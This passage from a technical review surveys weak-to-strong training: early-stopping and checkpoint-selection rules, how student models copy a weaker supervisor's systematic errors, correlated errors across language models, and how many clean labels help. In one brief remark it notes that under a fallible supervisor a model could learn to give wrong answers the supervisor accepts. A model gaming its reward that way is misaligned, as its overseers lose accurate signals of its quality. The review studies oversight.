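In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (November 2026), Baygorrea and Gomes removed the difference in training data by taking the noisy validation labels from the test images, so every rule chose among epochs of the same runs. They trained multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without any special structure for images, on MNIST digits. They compared noisy validation with 16 rules that use neither clean labels nor held-out data. Nine of these were versions of Label Wave with different windows and patience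 settings.

Most of the others stop at the peak of statistical complexity, a quantity the researchers were studying for its own sake. It is a prediction's uncertainty multiplied by its distance from equal probabilities for all classes, so it is zero when the student's predictions are completely uncertain or completely certain, and highest in between.

The table gives the clean accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch, in percentage points, when wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits:

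| Stopping rule | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 500 labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave, no smoothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, three-epoch window | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
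| Peak of complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |

Label Wave without smoothing did about as well as 5,000 noisy validation labels, which supports the view that its larger leads on CIFAR came mostly from the extra training data. Matching a good validation set without using one is still a strong result. The complexity rule shows how signals of this type can fail. It worked well with up to 40% wrong labels but failed badly above that, because the peak came after the network had started to memorize. Without an estimate of the noise rate, the experimenter could not have told from the training data whether there was too much noise for the rule to work.

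A user still has to choose among the 16 rules. Baygorrea and Gomes ranked them on half the test images and five of the ten random seeds, then tested the top-ranked rule, Label Wave without smoothing, on the other images and seeds. It lost an average of 0.5 points over noise rates from 20 to 80%, compared with 0.8 when using 1,000 noisy validation labels. But the ranking used clean labels, as they acknowledge, and they did not test whether ranking with noisy labels would have led to the same choice. The choice matters most at 80% noise, where the loss rises from 1.1 points without smoothing to 5.6 with a five-epoch window. Patience made no difference at noise rates from 20 to 80%.

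The results were similar on Fashion-MNIST and under pairwise noise. With pairwise noise at rates up to 40%, Label Wave lost 0.9 points on MNIST and 1.7 on Fashion-MNIST, and noisy validation lost 0.7 and 2.0. In all these tests the chance of an error depended only on the true class, so they did not cover errors that the network can learn from the input.

### Choosing checkpoints of a language model

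Counting changed classes is awkward for a language model that writes out its answers and may see each example only once. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a rule that compares final answers on held-out questions. Every checkpoint of a run answers every question, and the most common answer to each question serves as the reference. A checkpoint's score is

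agreement = share of questions on which it gives the most common answer

If five checkpoints answer a question with 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, the first, second and fourth each get a point. The rule keeps the checkpoint with the highest total. It uses held-out questions but no labels for them.

The main test covered 60 fine-tuning runs on mathematics problems, with 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. About 300 held-out questions were available for each selection. The table gives the average difference in accuracy on separate test questions, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

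| Rule | Compared with lowest validation loss | Compared with the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among checkpoints | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Accuracy on validation answers | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |

Choosing a checkpoint by agreement worked about as well as choosing it by accuracy on correct labels, but neither rule clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. Twelve new runs on commonsense questions showed the same pattern. There may have been little to gain from choosing. When Chang and colleagues picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 on the other, so most of the visible differences between checkpoints were due to chance.

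These runs had no deliberately wrong labels, and the models did not get much worse towards the end of training. Agreement works if checkpoints that are right give the same answer and those that are wrong give different ones. If seven of ten checkpoints have learned the same mistake from a supervisor, that mistake becomes the reference answer, and the rule penalizes the three checkpoints that still answer correctly. Saving more checkpoints late in the run would make this problem worse.

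In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers and learns from a reward for each. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, select checkpoints from the training log alone. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and the log records their rewards and how probable the model considered each word. The rule works in three steps:

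1. Take the questions from the last 100 training steps before the checkpoint.
2. Keep the few percent on which the model was least certain, measured by the average negative log-probability per token (roughly, per word).
3. Average the rewards on those questions.

The rule selects the checkpoint with the highest average. The reasoning is that most checkpoints do well on easy questions, so hard questions separate them better.

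The researchers fine-tuned three models of up to about a billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems and evaluated them on four tests, with three runs per setting. Their rule had the best score, or tied for it, in 20 of the 36 comparisons, while the last checkpoint did so in 7. The largest gains were on AMC 2023, a school competition. One model scored 56.7% there with the rule, 52.5% with the checkpoint selected using a validation set, and 47.5% with the last checkpoint. But this test has only 50 problems, and scores on it often varied by several points between runs.

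The rule needs no validation set, but the experiments used correct answers in two places. First, Nguyen and colleagues chose the share of uncertain questions by accuracy on MATH-500, which is also one of the four tests. The share was between 3 and 10% for models trained on the GSM8K problems. When this calibration is not possible, they suggest 3% for weaker models and 10% for stronger ones. Second, the rewards came from mathematics problems with known answers. If a fallible supervisor gave the rewards instead, a checkpoint could learn to give wrong answers that the supervisor accepts, and it would then score well on the questions used to choose the checkpoint.

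## Do these rules hold when the errors are systematic rather than random?

The theory behind these rules uses "noise" in two senses, and *Early stopping for conjugate gradients in statistical inverse problems* (Hucker and Reiß, 2024) treats both. Statistical noise is random and averages to zero for every input. Deterministic noise can take any form, as long as its total size stays below a known limit δ. A supervisor's systematic errors fit only the deterministic sense.

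A language model that always gives its most probable answer repeats the same error every time it is asked a question it gets wrong. These errors are deterministic noise if their total size has a known limit. They are not statistical noise, because the error on each such question doesn't average to zero.

### What the statistical rules converge to

Nguyen and Mücke make the usual statistical assumption that each label is the truth plus an error that averages to zero. The "truth" in their theorems is therefore the average label for each input, whether or not that average is correct. If a supervisor never changes its answers, the average label is the supervisor's answer, so a guarantee that the student approaches the "truth" as fast as possible means that it approaches a copy of its supervisor as fast as possible. The consequences below follow from the definitions, although the papers do not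 state them.

The discrepancy principle would never stop training if the supervisor always gave the same label for the same input. The labels for each input would have zero variance, so the threshold σ² would be zero. Under gradient descent, the misfit approaches zero without reaching it, so training continues until it hits the experimenter's limit. Smoothing doesn't help, because it multiplies σ² by another number and the result is still zero. Nguyen and Mücke's theorem formally excludes this case by requiring σ² to be positive.

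If the supervisor's answers vary when a question is repeated, the rule does stop training, but usually too late. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions, coded as 1 and 0. It is right 95% of the time on 80% of the questions and wrong 95% of the time on the other 20%. The variance of its answers is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on every question, while its average squared error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. Measuring the noise by asking each question repeatedly would therefore capture only about a fifth of the error. Under the rule, the rest would count as truth that the student still has to learn.

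The balancing principle fails more gradually. Its noise bound for predictions is roughly σ√N(λ)/√n, so quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound. But systematic mistakes are the same in the new labels as in the old ones, so the distance between two fits does not shrink with the bound. Any given penalty will eventually fail the comparison with a weaker one, and the rule will move towards full imitation of the flawed labels as more are added.

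The original two-pattern example, in which the supervisor adds a slowly learned mistake of size 0.5 to the truth, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the experimenter treats the mistake as random noise with σ = 0.5, offers the rule five ridge penalties (1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001), and uses the usual factor of four. Ignoring chance variation in the inputs, the rule makes these choices:

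| Weak labels | Penalty chosen | Share of the mistake copied | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 91% | 0.207 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 99% | 0.245 |

With 25 labels, the rule picks the best of the five penalties, but only because the noise bound happens to be large enough to hide the mistake. With 10,000 labels, it picks the weakest penalty, and the student is hardly better than its supervisor, whose error is 0.25.

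*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) also finds, for a family of theoretical language models, that training on weak labels gives a biased estimate of the true function, even if the labels are refined first. The paper constructs another procedure whose estimate converges to the true function as data accumulate, but calls for further research into methods that are also practical for real language models.

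### What a limit on the total error guarantees

Deterministic theory allows for systematic errors, but its guarantee for predictions is weak. Hucker and Reiß prove that when the discrepancy principle stops training at a misfit of c times δ,

distance from the student to the truth ≤ (c + 1) × δ

The proof takes one line. When training stops, the student is at most cδ away from the labels, and the labels are at most δ away from the truth, so the student is at most (c + 1)δ away from the truth. The result is stated for conjugate gradients, a faster relative of gradient descent, but this argument doesn't depend on how the student was trained.

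If δ is the supervisor's error, this bound does not guarantee that the student will be better than its supervisor. With c = 1, the student's error can be twice the supervisor's, or four times when squared. The bound tightens as c shrinks, and at c = 0, where the student copies every label, the student's error is at most δ, the same as the supervisor's. By this bound alone, the best policy would be never to stop early. Another of Hucker and Reiß's bounds holds at every training step, but it never falls below 2δ² for the squared error.

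In classical inverse problems, stopping early also keeps errors from being amplified in the recovered cause, but this reason doesn't apply if you only want good predictions.

A student can do as badly as the bound allows. Suppose the truth is 1.5 e1 and the supervisor, which understates everything by a third, gives e1, an error of 0.5. With the correct noise level and c = 1, training stops when the student's misfit to the supervisor's labels is 0.5. The student then predicts 0.5 e1, which is 1 away from the truth, twice the supervisor's error.

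Random errors allow a much better guarantee because they spread evenly over the patterns in the labels. If there are 1,000 patterns and a student has fitted only 20 of them, it has copied about 2% of the noise on average. A systematic error of the same total size could lie entirely within those 20 patterns.

We can also give the balancing principle a noise bound that doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. In the two-pattern example, a mistake of size 0.5 can move the predictions by at most 0.5, so with a factor of four, the rule allows two fits to differ by up to 2. No two of the five ridge fits differ by more than about 0.7, so the rule chooses the strongest penalty, which gives an error of 0.25, no better than the supervisor's. A factor of one would select the best of the five penalties, but the experimenter couldn't determine that from the labels.

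### When the student learns the mistake first

Suppose the truth is the slow pattern, e2, and the supervisor gives 0.5 e1 + e2, so its mistake is in the fast pattern. The supervisor's squared error is again 0.25, and the second section showed that no stopping time gives the student a lower error.

The discrepancy principle makes the error worse. By the time the student has learned much of e2, it has fitted all of e1, and the squared misfit is about exp(−0.02t). Training stops when this falls to the correct noise level of 0.25, near t = 69. The student then predicts 0.5 e1 + 0.5 e2, and its squared error is 0.50, twice the supervisor's. Half of this error comes from the copied mistake and half from the part of the truth the student hasn't learned. The balancing principle would do better here if it had 10,000 labels and treated the mistake as random. It would choose the weakest penalty, which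 moves the student towards imitating the supervisor, and imitation happens to work better in this case, with an error of about 0.25.

Nobody could tell from the labels and the noise level whether stopping was a good idea. If the truth were instead 0.5 e1 + 0.5 e2, the same labels would again have a squared error of 0.25. The rule would stop at the same time with the same student, and that student would match the truth exactly.

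An identity from Li and Cai shows what information is missing. For squared error,

supervisor's error − student's error = size of labels² − size of student's predictions² − 2 × overlap

The overlap is the inner product of the truth and the part of the labels that the student has not fitted. The other two terms on the right can be calculated without knowing the truth. In the example, they are 1.25 and 0.5, a difference of 0.75. If the truth is e2, the overlap is 0.5 and the student is worse than its supervisor by 0.25. If the truth is 0.5 e1 + 0.5 e2, the overlap is 0.25 and the student is better by 0.25.

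Early stopping therefore helps the student outperform its supervisor when what it has not yet fit is mostly the supervisor's errors, but training longer would be better when the remainder is mostly correct.

### Cases where the mistakes come late

In Oliveira and Paquette's random-feature networks, the supervisor's only fault is its small size, and most of its mistakes lie in patterns that the student learns slowly. Their formulas let us work out how the discrepancy principle would do, although they do not test it. Suppose the truth is a single pattern of unit size and the supervisor's squared error is ε. The labels then contain a share 1 − ε of the truth, plus a mistake of squared size ε(1 − ε). If the student has copied almost none of that mistake, the rule stops when

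(part of the truth in the labels still to be fitted)² + ε(1 − ε) = ε

The unfitted part is therefore ε. The student lacks another ε that the labels never contained, so its squared error is (2ε)², or 4ε². The lowest possible error is ε². With a supervisor error of 0.01, the rule gives a student error of 0.0004, which is 25 times smaller than the supervisor's.

This good result depends on an exact threshold. With a safety factor of 1.1, the student's error would be about 0.0032, only a third of the supervisor's. Raising the threshold by 10% leaves part of the truth unlearned, and that part is large compared with the small error the student should have.

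Oh and colleagues prove an even more favourable result for their small convolutional networks, which are trained on labels from a supervisor whose mistakes depend on the input. With abundant data, there is a stopping time at which the student fits every correctly labelled training example and none of the wrongly labelled ones. Its training error then equals the share of wrong labels, which is the error at which the rule based on the noise rate is meant to stop training.

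A student may also avoid a supervisor's mistake because it cannot represent that mistake. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study supervisors that confuse the task with its background. For example, the task may be to tell cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. In their linear model, the supervisor's features mix the animal with the background in a more complicated way than the student's do, so the student cannot reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes.

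If the minority is equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student, the student beats its supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If the proportions differ, the student may not beat its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Experiments on image collections supported this. Liu and colleagues also found that retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved the results, without anyone marking which images belonged to the minority.

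### Do language models learn a supervisor's mistakes late?

Burns and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, and much of it is encouraging. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes even without early stopping, and the trend held when the researchers measured cross-entropy loss instead of agreement. They suggest that pre-trained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pre-trained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

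The order of learning was often favourable too, since students typically improved for a while before they learned a real weak model's errors. Besides the random flips and the errors on the longest prompts, the researchers tried putting the same number of errors on:

- the shortest prompts
- the questions on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least certain
- the questions that this strong model answered correctly with the most confidence

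The students' performance varied widely between these versions.

Making the mistakes harder to copy doesn't always improve the student. When Burns and colleagues added random errors to the weak labels, students reproduced those labels less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. When they instead made the mistakes easy to copy by including the supervisor's answer in the prompt, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) was only 0.046 even with the auxiliary confidence loss, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

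These results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. Language models learn from so much human writing that they may already have features that predict what people will say, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors could be much easier for future models to copy than small models' errors were for the student models in their experiments. In terms of the two-pattern example, a human mistake could lie in a fast pattern even if a small model's mistake lies in a slow one.

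### Mistakes that supervisor and student already share

A student may also share some of its supervisor's mistakes before fine-tuning begins, because pre-training led both models to the same wrong answers. Stopping early cannot remove these mistakes.

Such shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

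More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Models of similar size also tended to make more similar errors, so a small supervisor and a large student may share fewer mistakes than two large models. This would fit Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied fewer errors.

Other recent comparisons also found that models' errors overlap substantially. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human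 forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since an event nobody could have predicted makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this also applies to the human forecasters.

The overlap is smaller on simple true-or-false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets. They calculate the share of false claims that both models accept as

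shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was about 0.25 for the models' written answers. If each model accepts 20% of the false claims, they would both accept 4% if their errors were independent and 8% at this correlation. The second model would then share 40% of the first one's mistakes instead of 20%. More than half of the supervisor's mistakes would still be ones that the student doesn't make on its own, and early stopping could in principle keep it from learning them.

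Choosing a supervisor from a different model family may not help much. In one version of the test, the researchers used a linear classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for two of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

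None of these comparisons trained one model on another's labels, so they do not show how fast a student would learn the remaining mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* comes closer because it trained students on weak labels. According to Li and Cai's summary, students gained more when their strengths complemented the supervisor's, and the supervisor's accuracy did not fully explain the difference.

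Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some systematic errors without correct labels. They ask a model about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that labels both true must be wrong about one.

The method misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those two answers don't contradict each other. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that contradictions revealed 30 to 78% of the errors shared by two models' written answers. The same check on a single supervisor would give a lower limit on its error rate. Using that limit as the noise level would tend to make the student train too long.

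### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have used the discrepancy principle or the balancing principle to stop or regularize a model fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels. Dinu's domain-adaptation experiments come closest to doing this with the balancing principle, but they relied on a measurable distance between two kinds of data, and nobody has a comparable measure of a weaker model's systematic mistakes.

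A direct test could reuse the setup of Burns and colleagues. For several pairs of supervisor and student, the experimenter would save checkpoints throughout training and use each rule to pick one. The rules would include the discrepancy principle, with the correct noise level and with levels somewhat too high or too low; the balancing principle, with noise bounds estimated from two halves of the data; selection on a weak validation set; and keeping the last checkpoint. The experimenter would then use clean labels to measure how much PGR each choice lost compared with the oracle choice.

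The test should compare the supervisor's real mistakes with the same number of random flips, and with the same number of errors placed on the longest prompts. If the reasoning above is right, the discrepancy principle should do much better with the random flips than with the long-prompt errors. The experimenter should also record the shares of correct and wrong labels that the student has fitted at every checkpoint, to show directly whether students learn a supervisor's mistakes later than the truth. The runs should include human supervisors as well as small models, since human mistakes may be easier for a language model to learn.

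## How much do a few correct labels buy?

An experimenter with a flawed supervisor can often pay an expert to label a few hundred examples correctly. The experimenter can then use these labels to choose the stopping time, estimate the supervisor's error rate for the discrepancy principle, or train the student further.

### Choosing a checkpoint or estimating an error rate

Suppose one checkpoint is 3 points more accurate than another, and on 10% of examples exactly one of the two is right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two models that answer the same n questions. In this case it is

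standard error = √((0.10 − 0.03²) / n)

Scoring both checkpoints on the same 440 clean labels gives a standard error of 1.5 points, which is half the true lead. Scoring them on separate sets of questions would take about 1,500 labels per set for the same precision, if their accuracies were 80% and 77%.

An experimenter who only wants to pick a checkpoint needs fewer correct labels. The better checkpoint scores higher about 98% of the time with 440 labels, 84% with 110 and 75% with 50. Averaged over right and wrong choices, the accuracy lost is about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.75 points, respectively. Establishing a true lead of 1 point would take about 4,000 labels, but picking the wrong checkpoint would then lower accuracy by only that one point.

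Real runs have more than two checkpoints, and many of them are nearly equal. In Chang and colleagues' main experiments, the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run were 3.5 points apart. With about 310 correctly labeled validation questions instead of 32, the chosen checkpoint scored only 0.3 points higher on mathematics. On commonsense questions, using 1,024 instead of 32 raised the score by 0.9 points. The training answers in those runs were not deliberately corrupted, so clean validation labels may help more when a student is copying a supervisor's mistakes.

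Estimating a supervisor's error rate takes a similar number of correct labels. With about 400, the estimate is usually within 4 percentage points of a true rate of 20%. You can use one estimate for a whole training run, and for other runs if the supervisor and the type of question stay the same. You can also use a clean validation set to score every checkpoint, but each additional checkpoint makes it more likely that one will score well by luck.

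The error rate gives less information than a clean validation set. Even an exact rate helps only if the student learns the supervisor's mistakes late, an assumption that a clean validation set doesn't require. The experimenter can also use the same 400 examples both to estimate the error rate and to score the checkpoints, since checking the supervisor's answers produces clean labels.

Weak labels can make an accuracy estimate from a small clean set slightly more precise. Suppose a student agrees with 70% of a very large set of weak labels. On the examples that also have clean labels, it scores 85% by the clean labels and 71% by the weak ones. The weak labels therefore understate its accuracy by about 14 points, and adding these to the 70% gives a corrected estimate of 84%.

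Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, corrections of this type help no more than doubling the number of clean labels would, even with unlimited weak labels. This limit applies here because any student worth selecting is more accurate than its supervisor. Measuring the student's accuracy as precisely as 400 clean labels would allow therefore takes at least 200 clean labels. In the paper's experiments, the corrections rarely cut the number of clean labels needed by more than half, and did so only when the best current models judged much weaker ones.

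### Training on the clean labels

Zhu and colleagues found weak validation labels nearly useless for choosing settings. They then measured how many clean labels were needed, and whether training on those labels would be better than using them for validation. Further training can produce a better student than any of the existing ones, which are all that validation can choose from.

When clean labels were used only for validation, a handful per class was usually enough for the student models to beat the weak labels. The gains levelled off at about 30 examples per class, or about 200 sentences for finding names in text, but on film reviews most methods kept improving beyond that.

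Thirty labels per class is 60 labels on a two-class task, far fewer than 440. The candidates differed in all their settings as well as in stopping time, so their accuracies were probably further apart. If two candidates differ by 14 points and exactly one of them is right on 30% of examples, about 57 labels are enough for the difference to be twice its standard error.

Zhu and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the clean labels alone. They compared the result with COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods, which used the same clean labels for validation:

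- With fewer than five examples per class, COSINE was better.
- With 10 per class, LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, beat COSINE on three of the four text-classification tasks. On the fourth, news topics, COSINE was still about 1% ahead of LoRA at 20 per class, but another method that trains few weights beat it.
- On the two tasks about relations between words, direct training often caught up at 10 to 20 per class.
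- For finding names, it needed 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other.

Direct training also removed the need to choose a stopping time. Zhu and colleagues trained every model for 6,000 steps with fixed settings, although the training loss usually converged within 300, and found that overfitting the clean examples did no harm.

They also fine-tuned the student on the weak labels, using the clean ones for validation, and then continued training it on the clean ones. After this second phase, ordinary fine-tuning did as well as or better than the elaborate methods on all eight datasets. With 50 clean examples per class (500 sentences for name recognition), the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets, compared with training on the clean examples alone.

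Clean labels seem to matter most when they contradict the supervisor's weak labels. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean labels that agreed with the weak ones, and found that performance was best at around 50% agreement and fell substantially above 70%. If a supervisor is right 80% of the time, a random sample of its answers would agree with about 80% of the clean labels, which is too many. An expert would have to check about 250 such answers to find 50 mistakes.

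### Harder tasks and larger models

*Stronger Than You Think* responds directly to these findings. It reproduced them on the older datasets, where training on clean labels alone usually matched the two-phase method with fewer than 200 labels. On new tasks with more classes, matching it took over 1,000.

Part of this disagreement disappears when we count labels per class. One of the new tasks sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories, so 1,000 labels come to only about 13 per category. In another, which looks for unfair terms in contracts, direct training still had not caught up at 200 labels. Over 90% of the sentences belong to one class, so fewer than 20 of those labels cover the other eight classes combined.

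But the number of classes does not explain everything. On ChemProt, which has ten types of relation between chemicals and proteins, better labelling rules raised the number of clean labels needed to catch up from about 800 to 1,600, measured by F1 score. The table gives test accuracy for ChemProt with the improved rules and for requests to a voice assistant:

| Task | Clean labels | Average per class | Clean labels only | Weak labels, then clean |
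|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt, 10 classes | 100 | 10 | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| ChemProt, 10 classes | 401 | 40 | 68.4% | 72.6% |
| ChemProt, 10 classes | 1,607 | 161 | 81.6% | 82.0% |
| Voice assistant, 18 classes | 127 | 7 | 75.3% | 81.1% |
| Voice assistant, 18 classes | 508 | 28 | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| Voice assistant, 18 classes | 2,033 | 113 | 89.8% | 89.9% |

Weak labels help considerably with about ten clean labels per class, but very little with more than a hundred. These results come from RoBERTa and similar models, which are small by current standards.

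Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested the two-phase method on larger language models. Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters was the supervisor, and Llama 3 with 8 billion was the student. They set the price of a clean label at a notional $1 and that of a weak label at $0.10, then looked for the best mixture at each budget. The budget also had to cover the validation labels. The results are averages over three yes-or-no tasks:

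| Budget | Accuracy of the best mixture | Share of weak labels in it |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $65, buying only weak labels worked best because the money could buy so few clean ones. At $257, the best mixture had about nine weak labels for every clean one. Asking for clean labels on the examples where the student was least certain after training on weak labels raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, although accuracy varied by about as much between repeated runs.

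Larger models seemed to need fewer clean labels. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, 256 to 1,024 clean examples brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but did so less reliably in the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose caution that the service's optimizations or the model's earlier training may explain part of that result.

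The case for training on clean labels has therefore held up in larger language models, though weak labels still help when clean ones are scarce. It is less clear whether the same few clean labels are still better used for training than for validation. Mallen and Belrose used weak validation labels to decide when to end the weak phase, so they did not test validation on clean labels. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two uses with current large language models.

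### When nobody can label the task correctly

Burns and colleagues were concerned with future tasks that people cannot judge. No clean labels would be available for those tasks, which would rule out all three uses.

Some clean labels may still arrive later, when a forecast comes true or fails, or when someone finds a security hole in a program that looked safe. These cases come from the right task but are not a random sample of it. The security holes that people eventually find may be easier to spot than the rest, so a student chosen for its performance on them could still miss the others.

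An experimenter can also plant examples whose answers are known. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trains a network to separate real astronomical events from false detections, but some detections labelled false are real. The researchers therefore add artificial events to the data and choose the checkpoint that misses the fewest of them. This check counts only missed events, so a network that called every detection real would get a perfect score. Someone could plant known flaws in code in the same way, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

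Clean labels are more plentiful for easier tasks. The experimenter would choose the stopping time, penalty or training method on questions that people can answer, then apply the same settings to harder questions that they can't.

In the two-pattern example, a stopping time can transfer badly to a harder task. If the student learns the truth on the harder task at a tenth of the original speed, stopping at the original best time of t = 4.6 leaves 63% of the truth unlearned. The student's error is then 0.40, worse than the supervisor's 0.25 and the 0.065 the student would reach under the discrepancy principle with the correct noise level.

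Carrying over an error rate may therefore be safer than carrying over a stopping time. But supervisors usually make more mistakes on harder questions, so a rate measured on easy ones would tend to make the student train too long.

There is little direct evidence on how well settings transfer between tasks. Burns and colleagues tuned settings with true labels on some tasks and reused them on others. Mallen and Belrose did the same with learning rates, which they tuned on two tasks. Neither paper reports how much better the settings would have been if tuned on each new task.

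Research on training with easy questions gives some indirect evidence. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty. They trained models on one level at a time. The benefit was largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, and some models did worse on distant levels than before training.

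They also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, mostly correlated weakly with difficulty for the models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on one mathematics dataset. A task that people consider easier may therefore be a poor stand-in for the harder one.

Other results are more favourable. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small graph problems also improved performance on larger ones for every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning. But most of the experiments on weak labels use plain fine-tuning.

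The best test of whether training methods carry over to new tasks comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Anthropic's AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Wen, Qiu and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat preferences and applied them to checking mathematics and code. They let themselves retune the settings, which would be difficult without clean labels for the new task. One method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code.

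Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top-performing methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a different set of chat preferences. The best configuration improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they asked it only to choose between two replies with a single token.
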